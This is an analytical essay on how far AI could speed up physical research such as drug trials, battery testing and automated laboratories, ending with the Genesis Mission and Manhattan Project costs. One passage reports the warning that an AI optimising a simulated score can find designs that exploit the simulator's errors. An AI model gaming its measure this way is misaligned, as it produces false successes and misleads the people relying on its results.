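Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this limit in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use a shopping trip to show how the part of a task that isn't sped up limits the total gain. The trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three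 times as fast.

Suppose a share s of a project's time is fixed and everything else becomes S times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/S), which can never exceed 1/s.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to whole fields. Thinking and routine work might make up 90% of what slows pure mathematics, in which case AI could make the field at most 10 times faster. In commercial aviation, AI might be able to help with only 30%, because manufacturers also have to test prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets of aircraft. That would limit the speedup to about 1.4 times. These shares are guesses, and Duraisamy accepts that they could change if AI found new ways to do the physical work.

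One materials example is the search for a longer-lasting battery. A test cell that takes an hour to charge and an hour to discharge needs about six weeks to complete 500 cycles. Suppose each round of research also includes three weeks of planning and analysis, two weeks of making the material and building the cells, and a week of measuring the wear, for a total of 12 weeks. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly, each round would still take nine weeks. If robots also made the preparation and measurement almost instant, the six weeks of cycling would remain, so s is one half and the project can go at most twice as fast.

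A new drug takes much longer to develop. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger 2024), a study for the US health department, estimates the average length of each stage. Some stages overlap, so the third column gives how long each stage runs before the next can start. These figures rely partly on ratios from an older study.

| Stage | Average length (months) | Months until the next stage or approval | Average patients per trial |
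|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 | 31.2 | None |
| Phase 1 trials, mainly of safety and dose | 27.8 | 16.6 | 51 |
| Phase 2 trials, for early evidence that it works | 34.0 | About 27 | 235 |
| Phase 3 trials, for confirmation | 38.0 | About 26 | 630 |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 16.2 | 16.2 | None |

The total is about 117 months, or nearly ten years. AI that finished all the laboratory and animal work instantly would save 31 months. The remaining 86 months are about 73% of the total (s ≈ 0.73), so the drug would arrive at most 1.4 times as fast.

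Other sources give longer times for the human stages. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval, based on 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. If trials and review take ten years, the ceiling falls to about 1.3.

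### How much of a clinical trial is waiting on biology

Those ceilings assume that AI can't shorten the trials themselves, which is too pessimistic. Applied Clinical Trials reports that recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* reports that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. Companies spend much of that time making decisions and preparing, and AI could help with both. The Applied Clinical Trials article argues this, though its author is an executive at IQVIA, which sells trial services.

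Drugs can go from first human trial to approval in under three years when little goes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, took 984 days. A combination treatment for cystic fibrosis took 1,043 days, while the same company's three earlier drugs for the disease had each taken more than 2,000. They attribute the improvement to experience and greater certainty about what the regulator would accept. A rejected first application added more than two years to the FDA's review, so AI that prepared better applications could save some companies a lot of time.

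If every drug needed no laboratory time and got through its trials as quickly as osimertinib, the whole process would be about 3.6 times as fast. Most drugs couldn't get through trials that quickly. Osimertinib first received accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit, and received full approval four years after the first trial.

Getting a drug to patients ten times as fast would leave less than 12 months for the whole process. The FDA's review alone took a median of 11.7 months in 2024, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Amodei's forecast of tenfold faster progress in biology therefore depends on running many more projects at once or on different rules. Rules can change, and AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the FDA began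 requiring one trial for approval by default, instead of two. But if a company would have run both trials at the same time, dropping one saves little time, though it saves money and requires fewer patients.

### More experiments, better choices and more information

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they expect this to limit progress much less than the shopping trip suggests. Better reasoning can extract an answer from old data, find a quicker test or combine several tests in one. They point out that engineers already do this when experiments are expensive. Designers fit as many instruments as they can on a space probe because they can't quickly send another.

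Running experiments in parallel requires many more experiments when each result determines what to try next. Suppose a project needs five rounds, and each result determines which of ten possible experiments to run in the following round. A laboratory could run every possible path at once and finish in the time of a single round, but it would need 11,111 experiments instead of five. It would also have to know all the follow-up experiments in advance.

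Testing more drugs in parallel requires more volunteers. Sertkaya and Berger's averages for trial size, number of trials and failure rates imply roughly 5,300 volunteers for each approved drug, counting those in trials of drugs that failed. The IQVIA Institute counted 53 new medicines launched in the United States in 2025. Launching ten times as many would take about 2.8 million volunteers at the same failure rates. They must have the right disease and agree to take part, which rules out most people, though 2.8 million is a small share of the world's population. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind warn that AI could make recruitment harder by designing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients.

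Choosing better experiments would reduce the number needed. About 8.5% of the drug candidates that begin laboratory work reach the market, and the largest loss is in Phase 2, where 64% fail. If AI picked candidates well enough to double the Phase 2 success rate, the same number of new candidates would produce twice as many drugs. Each drug might still take as long to develop, but a company looking for its first success would waste fewer years on failures.

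Some early evidence suggests that AI helps companies choose better drug candidates. IQVIA (2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at emerging drug companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three-year period, a higher rate than for other programmes at similar companies. The average in Sertkaya and Berger's data is 60%. If success rates in later phases stayed the same, raising the Phase 1 rate from 60% to 75% would yield a quarter more approved drugs. However, Phase 1 mostly tests safety, and companies that use AI may differ in other ways. The harder test is whether these drugs also do better in Phase 2.

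AI could also get more information from each experiment. A laboratory that wants to test seven changes to a recipe can try different combinations of them in eight batches and use all eight to estimate the effect of each change. This is much more efficient than testing one change at a time, but it works only if the effects roughly add up, and in living things they often don't. McCarty describes an experiment in which scientists deleted a major signalling gene in mice. About 40% of the animals died soon after birth, while the rest appeared normal, because other proteins can often do the job of a missing one.

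New instruments may help more than clever experimental design. McCarty describes a method that measures up to 10,000 genes at once inside single cells, and others that sample a cell's RNA without killing it. When measurement kills the cell, scientists need a separate sample for every moment they want to study. Following one living cell lets them record the whole sequence of changes in a single experiment, although the experiment still takes as long as the changes do.

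Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of what people can do when they keep working on the slowest step. The project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better equipment. Their average pace in those years must have been at least five times that of the previous eleven, which is good evidence that laboratory methods can improve quickly. But the whole project was only 15% faster than planned, because the better methods arrived late. AI researchers would gain much more if they could develop such methods at the start.

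### Quicker tests and faster-growing cells

A quicker test can raise the ceiling. In the battery example, suppose the first 50 charging cycles are enough to predict how long a cell will last. Cycling then takes about four days instead of six weeks. If AI and robots have made everything else almost instant, a round that used to take 12 weeks becomes about 20 times as fast, compared with twice as fast when cycling takes six weeks. The researchers would first have to run some cells to the end to check the prediction, and repeat the check for any material that wears out in a different way.

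For years, regulators have approved some drugs on early signs of benefit, with mixed effects on development time. After adjusting for other differences between drugs, Brown and colleagues found that accelerated approval was associated with development times about three years shorter (95% range 1.5 to 4.5 years). More recent drugs show no such advantage in the United States. AJMC reports that drugs approved between May 2021 and December 2024 took 9.35 years from the first human trial to insurance coverage if they used a faster pathway, and 9.22 years if they did not. This comparison combines several kinds of fast pathway and doesn't adjust for the type of drug, so it is weak evidence that early signs save no time, but it does show that shortening one stage need not shorten the whole process.

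Biologists can also replace a slow-growing organism with a faster one. Growing one cell into about a billion takes thirty doublings. *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, doubles every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so it takes ten hours. *Vibrio natriegens*, another bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes and takes less than five hours. Human cells divide about once a day and take about a month.

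These gains are useful but limited. To clone a piece of DNA, a biologist amplifies it, pastes it into a loop of DNA and inserts the loop into living cells. Each step takes between several hours and a day. McCarty estimates that bacteria that grew twice as fast, or a method that needed no bacteria, would save a day or two. That would make a week-long procedure 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

Fast-growing bacteria are good for making DNA and proteins, but they can't show how a human nerve cell ages. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so studying it in a few weeks requires animals or cultured cells, which may not behave like a patient. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest more radical tools, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug researchers want to test, or one that responds to radio signals from an AI. They give no evidence that either would be easy to build. Inventing such a tool would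 itself require slow experiments, even if it made later ones much faster.

### Whether simulations can replace experiments

A good enough simulation would remove the wait. McCarty says that more than a hundred scientists are working towards a "virtual cell", a computer model that predicts what a real cell will do. McCarty hopes to see one that works, but argues that nobody can build it by computation alone because biologists don't yet know enough about real cells. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, biologists don't know what hundreds of the about 4,400 protein-coding genes do.

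The proposal to grow a workforce from engineered organisms relies on a century or two's worth of AI work on simulators. A critic compares that work to forecasting rainfall with a model trained only on British data. The model would probably do badly in the United States, and another 200 years of studying British weather would not provide the missing information. The proponent answers that the simulators would work from basic chemistry and physics as well as patterns in biological data.

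The answer is partly persuasive, because the laws of physics are the same in both countries and a weather model built on them can work in either. But researchers still needed a great deal of data to build such models. Duraisamy credits the success of AI weather forecasts to more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways to feed them measurements from physical sensors. He also says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes in seconds, learned from data that took perhaps 100,000 years of doctoral students' work to collect.

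Some biological predictions hold for organisms outside the training data. McCarty reports that Cultivarium, a non-profit research group, trained a model to predict the growing conditions of microbes from their genomes, including microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. The model was 92% accurate in predicting whether they tolerate oxygen and 73% accurate in predicting their best temperature. These are simple traits that have evolved in many species. An engineered animal would have no close relatives for a model to learn from, and its designers would need to predict how thousands of parts interact over weeks or months. The critic therefore has the stronger argument about engineered organisms, though not about every use of simulation.

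Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter candidates and physically testing those that pass. A filter that correctly rejects 99 of every 100 candidates cuts the number of laboratory tests a hundredfold, though each remaining test takes as long as before. They also warn that AI is good at finding flaws in whatever measure it is optimising. If it searches millions of designs for the highest simulated score, some of the top designs will score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.

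Old data can also leave the cause of a result unclear. Hospital records can show that patients who took a drug recovered more often, but doctors may have given it to healthier patients. An experiment can rule that out by assigning the drug at random.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that scientists often demand more tests than they need. Einstein's general theory of relativity already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so a careful reasoner could have accepted it years before astronomers first checked it against new observations during the solar eclipse of 1919. This is a fair point about physics, where a few equations explain precise measurements of simple systems. In cell biology, often nobody has yet made the measurements that could support a theory in this way.

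### How many researchers can usefully work at once

The limits discussed so far come from the experiments. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit on the researchers. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" that divides up their work and recombines the results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example.

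Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. The factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers work on it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might later let them rebuild the factory much faster. There is therefore always a limit on how quickly the factory can improve, though that limit rises as technology gets better.

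What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly that limit rises.

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, it never holds them back, and the usual growth models still apply.
- If it improves faster than the technology that researchers are working on, but more slowly than research inputs grow, progress still explodes, though it takes longer.
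- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when AI replaces human researchers, because copies of one AI can share notes and start with the same knowledge. But that gain doesn't shorten experiments whose steps must follow one another. A million well-coordinated AI biologists would still have to wait for the first round of results before planning the second. Trammell's argument is about research in general and he applies it mainly to AI software, but this limit on sequential experiments applies more strongly to laboratory work.

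Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would be fairly cheap for software. A similar test in biology would need enough laboratory equipment to keep the largest group busy.

### When some tasks stay slow

Money that AI saves on one task can pay for more of another. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this in a model where a laboratory has a fixed budget and must perform many different tasks. The rate of progress is proportional to

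[∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

where r(j) is how much of task j the laboratory gets done and θ measures how badly a weak task holds back the rest. Jones takes θ to be negative, which means that no amount of success at some tasks can make up for complete failure at another. The main examples use −1. That is the harmonic mean, which Amdahl's law also uses, and it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

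The table gives the highest possible speed-up if AI becomes infinitely productive, assuming that machines and other non-labour inputs initially account for a third of research spending.

| Work at which productivity becomes infinite | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines already do | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of what people do | 4 times |
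| The same, plus 90% of what people do | 225 times |

If a third of the work takes no time, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 squared, because the laboratory also saves a third of its budget and spends it on the remaining tasks, which then go 1.5 times as fast. This assumes that more technicians could finish those tasks sooner. More money can't speed up a cell culture or a six-week battery test, so 1.5 is the better guide for the parts of a project that depend on such processes.

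The 225-fold figure also holds only if microscopes, centrifuges and buildings become infinitely productive. If half of the work machines now do stayed as it is, the same calculation would give a speed-up of about 18-fold. That is still very large, and the result shows why Jones puts more weight on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does them. With θ at −1, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over at least about half of human research tasks.

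The value of −1 is the median across hundreds of scientific and technological fields in a study that Jones co-wrote. However, that study compared people in research teams and did not vary what machines could do. Jones also points out that computers do in a minute calculations that would take an economist a lifetime, yet economics has not sped up to match. But people still had to do the rest of the thinking, as they did with other research tools.

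### Estimating one technology at a time

A single figure for how much AI speeds up "science" would hide most of these differences. In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed estimating development times one technology at a time. A researcher would define a technology and state what the AI can do and how many copies are available. They might assume, for example, that each copy matches a good remote worker and needs one high-end chip to run. They would then work out how long development would take or what resources it would need.

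Epoch AI argues that researchers can reason from expert-level AI, even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A finding that expert-level AIs would take decades wouldn't rule out a shortcut by smarter AIs, but it would show what that shortcut has to achieve.

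Epoch AI also notes that engineers have sometimes worked out a technology long before anyone could build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. They are also better evidence that people can predict what is possible than that they can predict how long it will take. The proposal depends on the second kind of prediction, which is harder.

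The estimates should differ between chips, materials and medicine because the slow steps differ. Chip designers can test much of a design in simulation, and they can measure a finished chip's speed and power use almost immediately. Their main delay is manufacturing. Unlike drug developers, they don't need trial volunteers or a regulator's approval that the product is safe and effective.

How much AI can shorten experiments varies more for materials. Researchers can already predict millions of new crystal structures by computer, as Tomašev and colleagues note, but they still have to make and test the promising ones, and some of the ingredients are scarce. One measurement may be enough if the goal is a material that conducts electricity well. If the material has to survive 20 years in a bridge or a reactor, the project's length depends on whether a shorter test can reliably predict the damage.

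Medicine will probably be slowest, but timelines will vary greatly between treatments. Cancer drugs in the United States took a median of 7.9 years from the first human trial to insurance coverage, compared with 9.3 years for all new drugs, according to AJMC. Doctors can see within months whether a tumour is shrinking, but a drug that slows ageing might need decades of testing unless researchers first find an early sign that reliably predicts longer life.

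## What automated laboratories and centrally directed programmes have shown

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Several laboratories now work at least partly in this way, and their results can be compared with estimates of how much AI could speed up physical research. Many of those results lack a baseline, such as the time a skilled person would need with the same equipment.

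### Faster rounds and false discoveries

The University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory jointly run the A-Lab, which makes and tests new solid materials. Robots mix powders, bake them and use X-rays to identify what has formed. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the laboratory completes this cycle roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

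The gain can be this large because the cycle involves few long waits. For battery materials, the A-Lab measures how easily ions move through a sample, which is much quicker than charging and discharging a battery 500 times. The hundredfold gain is also relative to one person, who has to sleep and can handle only a few samples at a time. Some of it probably comes from running more samples at once, which a larger staff could also do.

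In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. The robots had made the samples quickly, but people still had to identify them.

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) describes AI agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to improve the next designs. It reports proteins that bind to cancer targets at single-digit nanomolar concentrations, so a few billionths of a mole per litre are enough to occupy half of the target molecules. That is strong binding, but only an early step towards a drug.

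One of Google's screens looked for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the system appeared to have found a better molecule. Controls, comparison tests that help rule out misleading signals, then showed that the molecule did not actually recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

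The agent used a failure to improve its designs, as a self-driving laboratory should. But without the controls, it could have spent many more rounds improving a signal unrelated to myoglobin, and faster rounds would only have produced more false successes. Automated laboratories therefore have to use some of their capacity for controls, which reduces the number of new designs they can test. The screen shows that the cycle can work, but not how much time it saves, because 张 gives no number of rounds and no comparison with a human team. Google calls the system a research prototype.

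### Better designs and fewer tests

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports the clearest figures, from a test in which two of the company's Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. They succeeded with 14, and 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked. Anthropic says this task has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

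The historical comparison exaggerates what the AI agent added. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the paper behind the result, explains that specialised software already lets experts find binders for many targets with only tens of designs. A campaign still takes expertise and days of running the software, so Claude saves days of skilled work, not months, compared with a specialist who has the latest tools. That would still matter to a laboratory with hundreds of targets and only one such specialist.

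A high success rate also reduces laboratory work. If each design had an independent 22% chance of working, a laboratory that tested ten would have a 92% chance of finding at least one binder. If each had a 1% chance, the laboratory would have to test nearly 250 for the same chance of finding one. In practice the chances are not independent, because some targets are harder than others, but good designs can still replace much of the testing.

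OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated more of the cycle. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells. The aim was to lower the cost and raise the titer, the amount of protein in a given volume. Ginkgo's software turned the designs into instructions for robots, and people did little except prepare, load and unload the materials.

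Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* calls the speed of the experiments unprecedented. The task suits automation unusually well because cost and titer are plain numbers and no test requires growing a new organism. Few questions about disease are so easy to score. Lila's *Building the Agent-Driven Era of Science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* describes a broader ambition, in which "AI Science Factories" test hypotheses from many fields and a model learns from its mistakes. It is the company's own description of its method and does not measure how much faster the method makes discoveries.

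Hur and Lee's *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (July 2026) proposes an agent that would reduce both the number of experimental rounds and the cost of each one. The agent would choose experiments by combining scientific knowledge with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that balances testing promising conditions against testing uncertain ones. It would also replace expensive measurements with cheap ones when it could confidently predict the expensive result. For example, a quick hardness test can indicate how much pulling force a metal will withstand, unless the metal contains hidden pores.

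Hur and Lee have not yet reported results. They plan to compare their agent with human-guided experiments, random search, grid search (trying combinations at regular intervals) and ordinary Bayesian optimisation, giving each method the same number of experiments. These are good baselines because a laboratory that already has robots could use any of them without an AI agent.

A 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues casts doubt on whether some earlier agents learned from experimental results. When the researchers randomly shuffled the results before giving them to the agents, the agents often chose the same next experiments. An agent like that might still make good choices from general knowledge, but it would gain nothing from extra rounds of experiments. Today's models are much stronger, and Google's agent evidently did respond to its failed result. Repeating the shuffling test would show whether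 current agents reliably learn from experiments, and it would cost little because it needs no new laboratory work.

### Setting up the laboratory

Robots can usually run only the procedures their engineers planned for. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) says that connecting a laboratory's instruments typically takes weeks or months, and claims that the company's new standard cuts this to hours or minutes. If so, the gain would depend on how often a laboratory changes its methods. A project with eight weeks of set-up and four weeks of experiments would finish in a third of the time if the set-up took no time, while a laboratory that repeats one procedure all year would gain almost nothing.

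*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Toronto that does much of this set-up itself. Researchers give it a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and a list of the equipment. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then builds a simulated copy of the laboratory, works out what the robots need to learn and plans their movements in the simulation. The robots refine the delicate movements by trial and error on the real equipment.

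In the main test, the system made quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow when illuminated. It wrote a protocol of 236 commands for a liquid-dispensing robot, which filled a plate of 96 small wells with 48 combinations of acidity and ingredients. A robotic arm then took the plate through 19 stages of sealing, moving and loading, and an instrument kept it at 60 °C for eight hours while measuring the light. The brightest well was among the most alkaline.

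The system ran a single plate and did not use the result to design a second one. The work therefore tested whether AI could prepare and run an experiment, not whether it could make discoveries in fewer rounds. Heating would also have taken eight hours however quickly the AI had prepared the experiment.

In a second test, the system took about 90 minutes to model the 28 fluid channels of an existing chemistry platform. It then predicted, to within 1.4 seconds, when liquid would arrive after journeys of 5 to 10 minutes. An agent used the platform to run a light-driven reaction ten times. In the seven comparable runs, the measure of product formed varied only from 0.30 to 0.36, which is better evidence of reliable operation than of improved chemistry.

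The Toronto system also designed a missing holder for sample vials, printed it in plastic and installed it. Its more ambitious work, including a laboratory building where mobile robots carry samples between floors, exists only in simulation. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time the system saves, and name that as the next step. Nobody timed a human engineer on the same job, so setting the 90 minutes against the usual weeks or months gives only a rough comparison.

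For some tasks, the AI's cycles of reasoning, writing code and checking the result were too slow for the chemistry, so the system saved successful actions as ordinary programs that run without AI. The AI takes over again only when something unexpected happens.

### The work left to people

These projects divide labour very differently. Robin, an AI agent that proposed new uses for existing drugs, is at one extreme. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that experiments on isolated human cells supported Robin's proposals, but that people did the laboratory work.

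| Project | Work of AI and robots | Work of people |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Make and measure samples, propose the next experiments | Set the direction, improve the machines, fix faults |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Design experiments and run most of the procedure | Prepare, load and unload materials |
| Google's agents | Design molecules, plan and run tests, revise the designs | Review molecular sequences, check plans, supervise robots |
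| Toronto quantum dots | Write the protocol, fill and move the plate, take measurements | Set the goal, make the starting solutions, approve the plan |
| Claude's protein designs | Design proteins for each target | Write general instructions for a design campaign |
| Robin | Propose drugs and experiments | Name the diseases, run the experiments |

People are involved in every project, even where robots do most of the handling. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or spilled sample can halt work overnight until a graduate student logs in to fix the problem. Less obvious faults are harder to deal with. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples among the dangers in automated biology. In Toronto, some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure.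 An automated laboratory could easily miss a fault like the leaking gasket that held up Rodriques's team for six months.

Some scientists have practical reasons for keeping AI away from their experiments. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. They found three barriers:

- Mistakes can be very costly, as when a neuroscientist implants sensors in a rodent's brain.
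- Laboratories and field sites can be awkward places to use AI, for example when a biochemist is working in sterile conditions.
- Scientists rely on knowledge that they find hard to put into words, such as how a fusion fuel capsule should feel when they handle it.

The interviewees mostly wanted AI to monitor experiments, organise a laboratory's knowledge or do chores, and they wanted to keep doing the science themselves. Twelve interviews can reveal reasons for caution, but they are too few to show how common those reasons are. Most of the interviewees were also thinking of chatbots, not robots that can see and touch.

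Better equipment may remove part of the third barrier. The Toronto robot could make its most precise insertions only after it had a sensor for force and twisting, because cameras did not show the moment of contact. The sensor gave it a simple version of the "feel" that the fusion scientists described. But on the chemistry platform, a person still had to help decide how far to insert a needle into a vial, because the cameras could not show the depth.

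### From one laboratory to a whole field

A very fast laboratory can have little effect on its field. If automation made 5% of a field's work 100 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the field would move only about 5% faster. The gain would be larger if the automated work had been delaying the rest, or if its results made other experiments unnecessary. Measuring the effect on a field would require following confirmed discoveries across many laboratories for years, but each project in the table followed one system on a few tasks.

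Hur and Lee argue that where experiments are slow and valuable, the bottleneck has already moved to testing. They infer this from the ability of AI systems to do the earlier stages of research about as productively as people, rather than from measurements of how laboratories spend their time.

If they are right, many laboratories will build up backlogs of untested ideas, but research can speed up even while a backlog grows. Suppose a team used to have ten ideas a month and test all ten. With AI it has 20 ideas and tests 12. It now tests 20% more ideas, yet its backlog grows by eight every month. Whether the team makes more discoveries depends on whether AI also helps it pick the best 12.

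Better selection could save a lot of time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a scientist who was so surprised by an insight from Co-Scientist, Google's AI research agent, that he asked the company whether it had seen what was on his computer. It had not, and having the insight at the start would have saved his team years. Google chose this striking example, however, and an average would have to include the suggestions that led nowhere. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine, where a test may settle only part of the question.

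### The Genesis Mission

The closest real example of centrally coordinated AI research is the Genesis Mission, which the US government launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and can draw on 17 national laboratories. Darío Gil, the official in charge, wants to "double the productivity and impact" of American research and development within a decade (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026).

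This goal is modest compared with the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. At that steady rate, and with constant research funding, the decade would produce about 14 years' worth of research at the original pace. The goal is also hard to measure, because "productivity" could mean more results for the same money, while "impact" depends on what the results are worth.

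Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported the first $320 million in awards, most of it for national laboratories. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The Department of Energy's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), which the department keeps up to date, also lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

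Even $5 billion in a single year would be only 0.5% of the roughly $1 trillion that Gil says the country spends annually on research and development. Genesis therefore could not double national research productivity through its own projects alone. Its tools and data would have to greatly raise the productivity of research it does not fund.

In October the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total and counted 297 projects in the first year. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes plans to build a simulated copy of an experimental fusion device, expand a database of RNA structures to five times its present size, and develop chips that can survive in space. Another project will develop a shared AI platform for designing and running particle accelerators at several national laboratories. These are plans, so they are not yet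 evidence of faster research.

Genesis is only partly centralised. It has one director and a common list of 26 scientific challenges, but universities, companies and national laboratories each lead their own projects. No single planner decides which experiment all of them should run next. This should protect the programme from committing all its resources to one mistaken idea, but it also makes Genesis a weak test of the argument for a single research plan.

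Shared data and equipment would bring it closer to such a plan, and the department says it "is building" a platform to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. FedScoop reported that, early in 2026, officials were preparing a "minimum viable product", or first basic version, for later that year. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that Gil has stressed the need for more data and computing power. If the bottleneck has moved to testing, as Hur and Lee argue, more computing power will help less than more laboratory capacity, unless simulations can replace many of the tests.

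The source of Genesis's funding is also disputed. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to the programme. More broadly, critics say the programme's goals are hard to reconcile with cuts to federal science agencies, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Gil has asked Congress for more research money and for a law to make the mission last. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis cannot substitute for the work of other agencies.

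Cuts to other research could cancel some of Genesis's benefit, because total research output depends on funding as well as productivity. A 10% cut in research funding would offset about a year and a half of the productivity growth that Genesis aims for. If Genesis takes money from other projects, a fair evaluation would also have to subtract the discoveries those projects would have made, which nobody can observe.

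## Whether physical research can accelerate before the wider economy expands

The Genesis Mission works mostly through existing national laboratories and supercomputers. A programme that made research in a whole field several times faster might need new laboratories and supercomputers, along with plants to make materials for its experiments. If the existing economy could supply these, a government or large company could start as soon as AI was ready to direct the work. If not, the economy would first have to build many more factories and power stations, and the physical route would depend on broad automation.

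### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives an idea of how much equipment a physical research programme can need. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending of $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945.

| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly for enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
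| Hanford, for making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, for designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |

Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the project's spending went on plants for producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode) and only 4% on Los Alamos. Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the material was produced, cost about $11 for every dollar spent on Los Alamos and other research. About 73% of the total went on "plant", which probably means construction and other one-off costs, and 27% on running the sites.

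These shares overstate what the research alone required, because the aim was to make weapons. But the scientists could not have done their most important experiment, the first test in July 1945, without a production plant, because it used plutonium, which nobody could buy. A smaller plant could have made enough plutonium for one test, but more slowly.

To save time, the project also paid for several methods at once, which probably cost more than trying them one after another. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants that used different methods, and the heavy water plants were a backup in case graphite did not work in the Hanford reactors.

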